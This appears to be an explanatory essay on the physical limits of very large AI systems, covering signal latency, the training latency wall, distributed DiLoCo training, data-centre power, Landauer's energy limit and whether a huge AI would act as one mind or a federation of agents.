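A higher *S* means the parts get through more steps while signals travel between them. In the human brain, signals travel at about 100 metres a second over about 10 cm, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. On a computer chip of 1999, it was between 0.001 and 0.01. Sandberg calculated that a mind that works as a whole within a tenth of a second, as a human mind roughly does, could extend over at most 30,000 km, even if its signals travelled at the speed of light, and that a mind a thousand times as fast could extend over only 30 km.

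Today's collectives are far from this limit because their members rarely communicate. In the Navier–Stokes run, each agent sent a message every 9 to 20 minutes on average. Spreading those agents over two continents would have added a twentieth of a second to each message. If half of them had been on Mars, a reply would have taken about as long as the time between an agent's messages, or longer.

### How large brains cope

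Signal delays also affect animal brains, where signals travel much more slowly than in computers. An elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Larger brains tend to have larger neurons, which lie further apart and need longer axons, the fibres that carry their signals. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes it only about 40% faster. Halving a delay this way therefore takes about four times the energy.

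Large brains mostly limit their connections instead, by grouping neurons with similar functions into modules that have many internal links and few long links to other modules. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that such specialisation compensates for the difficulty of connecting a bigger brain and doesn't show that the brain is smarter. A cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow isn't any smarter. Even with modules, wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains.

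But the brain's few long links matter a great deal. People whose brain areas communicate more directly tend to do better on tests of intelligence and working memory. Long links are easier for collectives of agents, because sending a message between distant agents takes hardly more energy than the computation that produced it, and agents can rearrange their links at any time.

### Why training needs chips close together

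Training a model requires far more frequent communication than running a collective. In a common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group works out how its copy's parameters should change to predict the text better. At every step, the groups average these changes and apply the result to all the copies. Otherwise the copies would drift apart, and each would learn from only part of the text. Within a group, the chips share one copy and may have to exchange results after every one or two large multiplications in a layer.

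Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates how these exchanges limit the size of a training run. Larger models need more text (about 20 tokens per parameter, by the paper's rule) and therefore more steps. If training has to finish in three months, each step has to become shorter as the model grows. Eventually training reaches a "latency wall", where each step is too short for the chips to exchange results, however many chips there are.

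With 120 layers, four exchanges per layer and 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least

4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough text to train a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters. The training would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP (floating-point operations, single calculations such as a multiplication).

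Training would become inefficient much earlier. Epoch AI estimated that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating, and expected the largest runs to reach that size in around three years. Both limits assume standard methods. Training needs fewer steps if each step can use more text without wasting it. A more optimistic estimate of how much text a step can use raised the efficiency limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

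The limit is far lower when the chips are far apart. If the chips that shared a copy of the model were 1,000 km apart, each exchange would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds. By the same formula, they could train a model of at most about 700 billion parameters in three months, using about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That compute is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known model in 2024.

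### Training across distant sites

Developers can avoid these long exchanges by giving each site a complete copy of the model and merging the copies less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that versions of this method had worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication. They could tolerate delays of several seconds, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. However, most tests had measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did other tasks after further training.

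Earlier versions still made every site wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed most of this waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model's parameters into 24 fragments, which a central program collects one at a time from the groups of chips that are ready. The program merges the versions of each fragment and sends back the result while the groups continue to train. If one group fails, the others keep training.

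Researchers at Google simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, one fails somewhere in the system every 26 seconds. Conventional training spent 58% of the available time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips, compared with 88% for training in eight decoupled groups. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text questions (69.7 and 69.8). The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the results for a million show what the method could do if failures behave as the simulation assumes.

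Coordinating the chips too loosely did harm the model. In a test with eight groups of chips running at different speeds, merging as soon as one group was ready lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. When the central program waited briefly for other groups to catch up, the score rose to 37.0, and no chips sat idle.

Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the whole model over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds. Doing that after every training step would have left the chips idle most of the time.

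These results make it less important to put all the chips for a training run on one site, but it is uncertain whether the method works as well for the leading models, which are much larger. The method doesn't remove the latency wall, because each site still has to take its training steps in order, and chips that share a copy of the model still have to be close together. The wall limits how large a model developers can train in a given time, but not how many agents can run on the finished model.

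### Power, chips and memory

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated September 4, 2026, ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. Another site may soon overtake it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A rough calculation shows how many agents such a site could hold. Suppose that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and has 200 gigabytes of memory, and that the model stores 100 kilobytes for every token in an agent's context. If we ignore the memory needed for the model's parameters, each chip has room for ten agents with contexts of 200,000 tokens, so the site could hold about 4.7 million agents. With contexts of one million tokens, only two agents would fit on a chip, and the site could hold about 950,000. The real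 numbers depend on the model, but longer contexts leave room for fewer agents.

Memory also limits speed, since chips have to read the model's parameters and the agent's context from memory to generate each token. Memory is scarce too. The Decoder identifies the bottlenecks in chip production as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit.

Even so, the supply of computing power is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over one year, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so a company that wants to run a million agents may have to outbid many other users.

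*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and the latency wall, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is ten times the later estimate of where training becomes inefficient, so reaching it may depend on finding ways to use more text per step. According to The Decoder, the report projected that a single site would supply 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run and a network of distant sites 2 to 45, so the main benefit of training across distant sites would be more power. Colossus 2 is already close to the lower end of the range for one site.

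Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) also considers growth to 2030 feasible. It names tighter regulation, less willing investors and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, though only the shortages are hardware limits.

### The minimum energy of a computation

Much further away are limits that no engineer can overcome. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information has a minimum energy cost:

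*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the information in the bit has to go somewhere. If it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

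Reversible operations don't have this minimum. Flipping a bit, for example, loses no information, because flipping it again restores the original. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps. But Sandberg points out that a computer that corrects errors has to erase them, so a real machine could use less energy than ordinary computing requires, though it would still use some.

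Lloyd also calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* to perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) elementary operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. If the entire mass became usable energy, *E* = *mc*² would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This total is the same for one fast processor and for many slow ones, since dividing the energy among *N* parts makes each part *N* times slower. Lloyd stressed that nobody may ever reach this maximum. In present computers, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the material and isn't used for computing.

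Heat is a more practical problem for very large machines. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface, so a larger one gets hotter. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later blog post by Sandberg, considers a solid ball of processors that give off 100 watts per cubic centimetre. If it cooled only by radiation, a ball with a radius of more than 29 cm would exceed 3,600 kelvin, the temperature at which the post assumes matter melts. Pipes and radiators allow a larger machine, but they take up space and lengthen the distances signals must travel.

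A machine can also be larger if its parts run more slowly, because they then produce less heat. In Sandberg's model of nearly reversible computing, parts that run at 3% of full speed produce a thousandth of the heat, so the radius can be a thousand times as large. The machine then has a billion times the volume and does about 30 million times as much computing. But its parts are much less able to act as one, because signals take a thousand times as long to cross the machine, while each computing step takes only about 30 times as long.

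### Forethought's estimates

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note for Forethought, estimates how much further AI can progress before such limits stop it. It measures this in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well software uses it.

| Source of progress | Estimated room for improvement |
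|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹³-fold (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁷) |
| More efficient chips of the present kind | about 200-fold |
| Chips close to Landauer's minimum | about 10⁶-fold in total |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 10⁵-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 10⁹-fold beyond that |

For chip technology, they assumed that one calculation erases about ten bits. Landauer's minimum then allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. For chip production, they estimated that AI could use 100 times its present share of the world's electricity, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the possible gains from software, chip technology and chip production gives a total of about 10²⁴-fold with energy from Earth, or 10³³-fold with all the Sun's energy.

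The software figure is the least certain. They estimated that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and expected GPT-6, then a future model, to need 10²⁹. If each calculation were equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching a person. They multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹² because people spend little time in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The result is an informed guess, not a limit derived from physics. It mainly concerns how efficiently developers can train a model, so it doesn't mean that the same chips could run 10¹³ times as many agents.

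Davidson and colleagues call the note rough and say they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. They left out human constraints such as regulation, and expect that progress could slow long before it reached the limits. If growth did continue, it would still reach some of these limits surprisingly soon. The 200-fold gain from present kinds of chip and the 300,000-fold increase in energy together allow about 60 million times today's computing. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in just under 20 years.

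### One mind or a federation

The limits on signals suggest that a very large AI would become a federation of separate minds. A chain of thought can't run faster than signals pass between the parts that produce it, so a fast mind has to stay small. To become more capable beyond that size, it has to add parts. If every part of a solid machine communicates with every other, doubling its radius multiplies the number of parts by 8 and the number of links by 64. The extra links add to the coordination work that agents have even when they are close together. Beyond some size, nearly independent minds that exchange only occasional messages work better than a single mind.

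These minds could start as identical copies, but each would learn different things and act on them before the others heard about them. When Mars is farthest from Earth, an agent there would write about 270,000 tokens before a reply arrived from Earth. That is about the size of the context window of an agent in Zhan and colleagues' self-organised collective, so the agent on Mars might have dropped its own question from its context before the answer came.

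If agents were faster, communication delays would matter over shorter distances. An agent that wrote a token every 10 microseconds, a thousand times as fast as in the table, would write 10,000 tokens while it waited for a reply from another continent.

Sandberg replies that the human brain also reacts faster than it can think as a whole. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower, higher-level systems step in when necessary, yet people still experience themselves as one mind. He suggests that a much larger mind could have many more such levels, with fast ones handling local events and slow ones setting the direction. In a later post, he adds that the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to such a hierarchy as a whole, even if it seemed frozen to the individual members.

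Agents can coordinate slow plans even when signals take a long time to arrive. A one-year plan leaves time for more than 11,000 exchanges between Earth and Mars, even if each takes 45 minutes. Agents that share the same goals can also predict much of what the others will decide and act without asking, though copies may not keep the same goals for long.

Small-scale experiments by Douillard and colleagues give the reply some support. Their eight groups of chips learned separately and at different speeds, yet regular merging kept them working as one model. But every group had the same training goal and merged each part of the model about once every 24 steps. At one second per step, a group on Mars would take 360 to 2,700 steps before it could receive an answer from Earth.

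Whether a distant group still belongs to the same mind therefore depends on how much it changes between messages. Agents that follow a fixed plan might stay similar to their copies on Earth for years, but agents that keep learning and rewriting their own goals could become a separate mind before the next message arrives.
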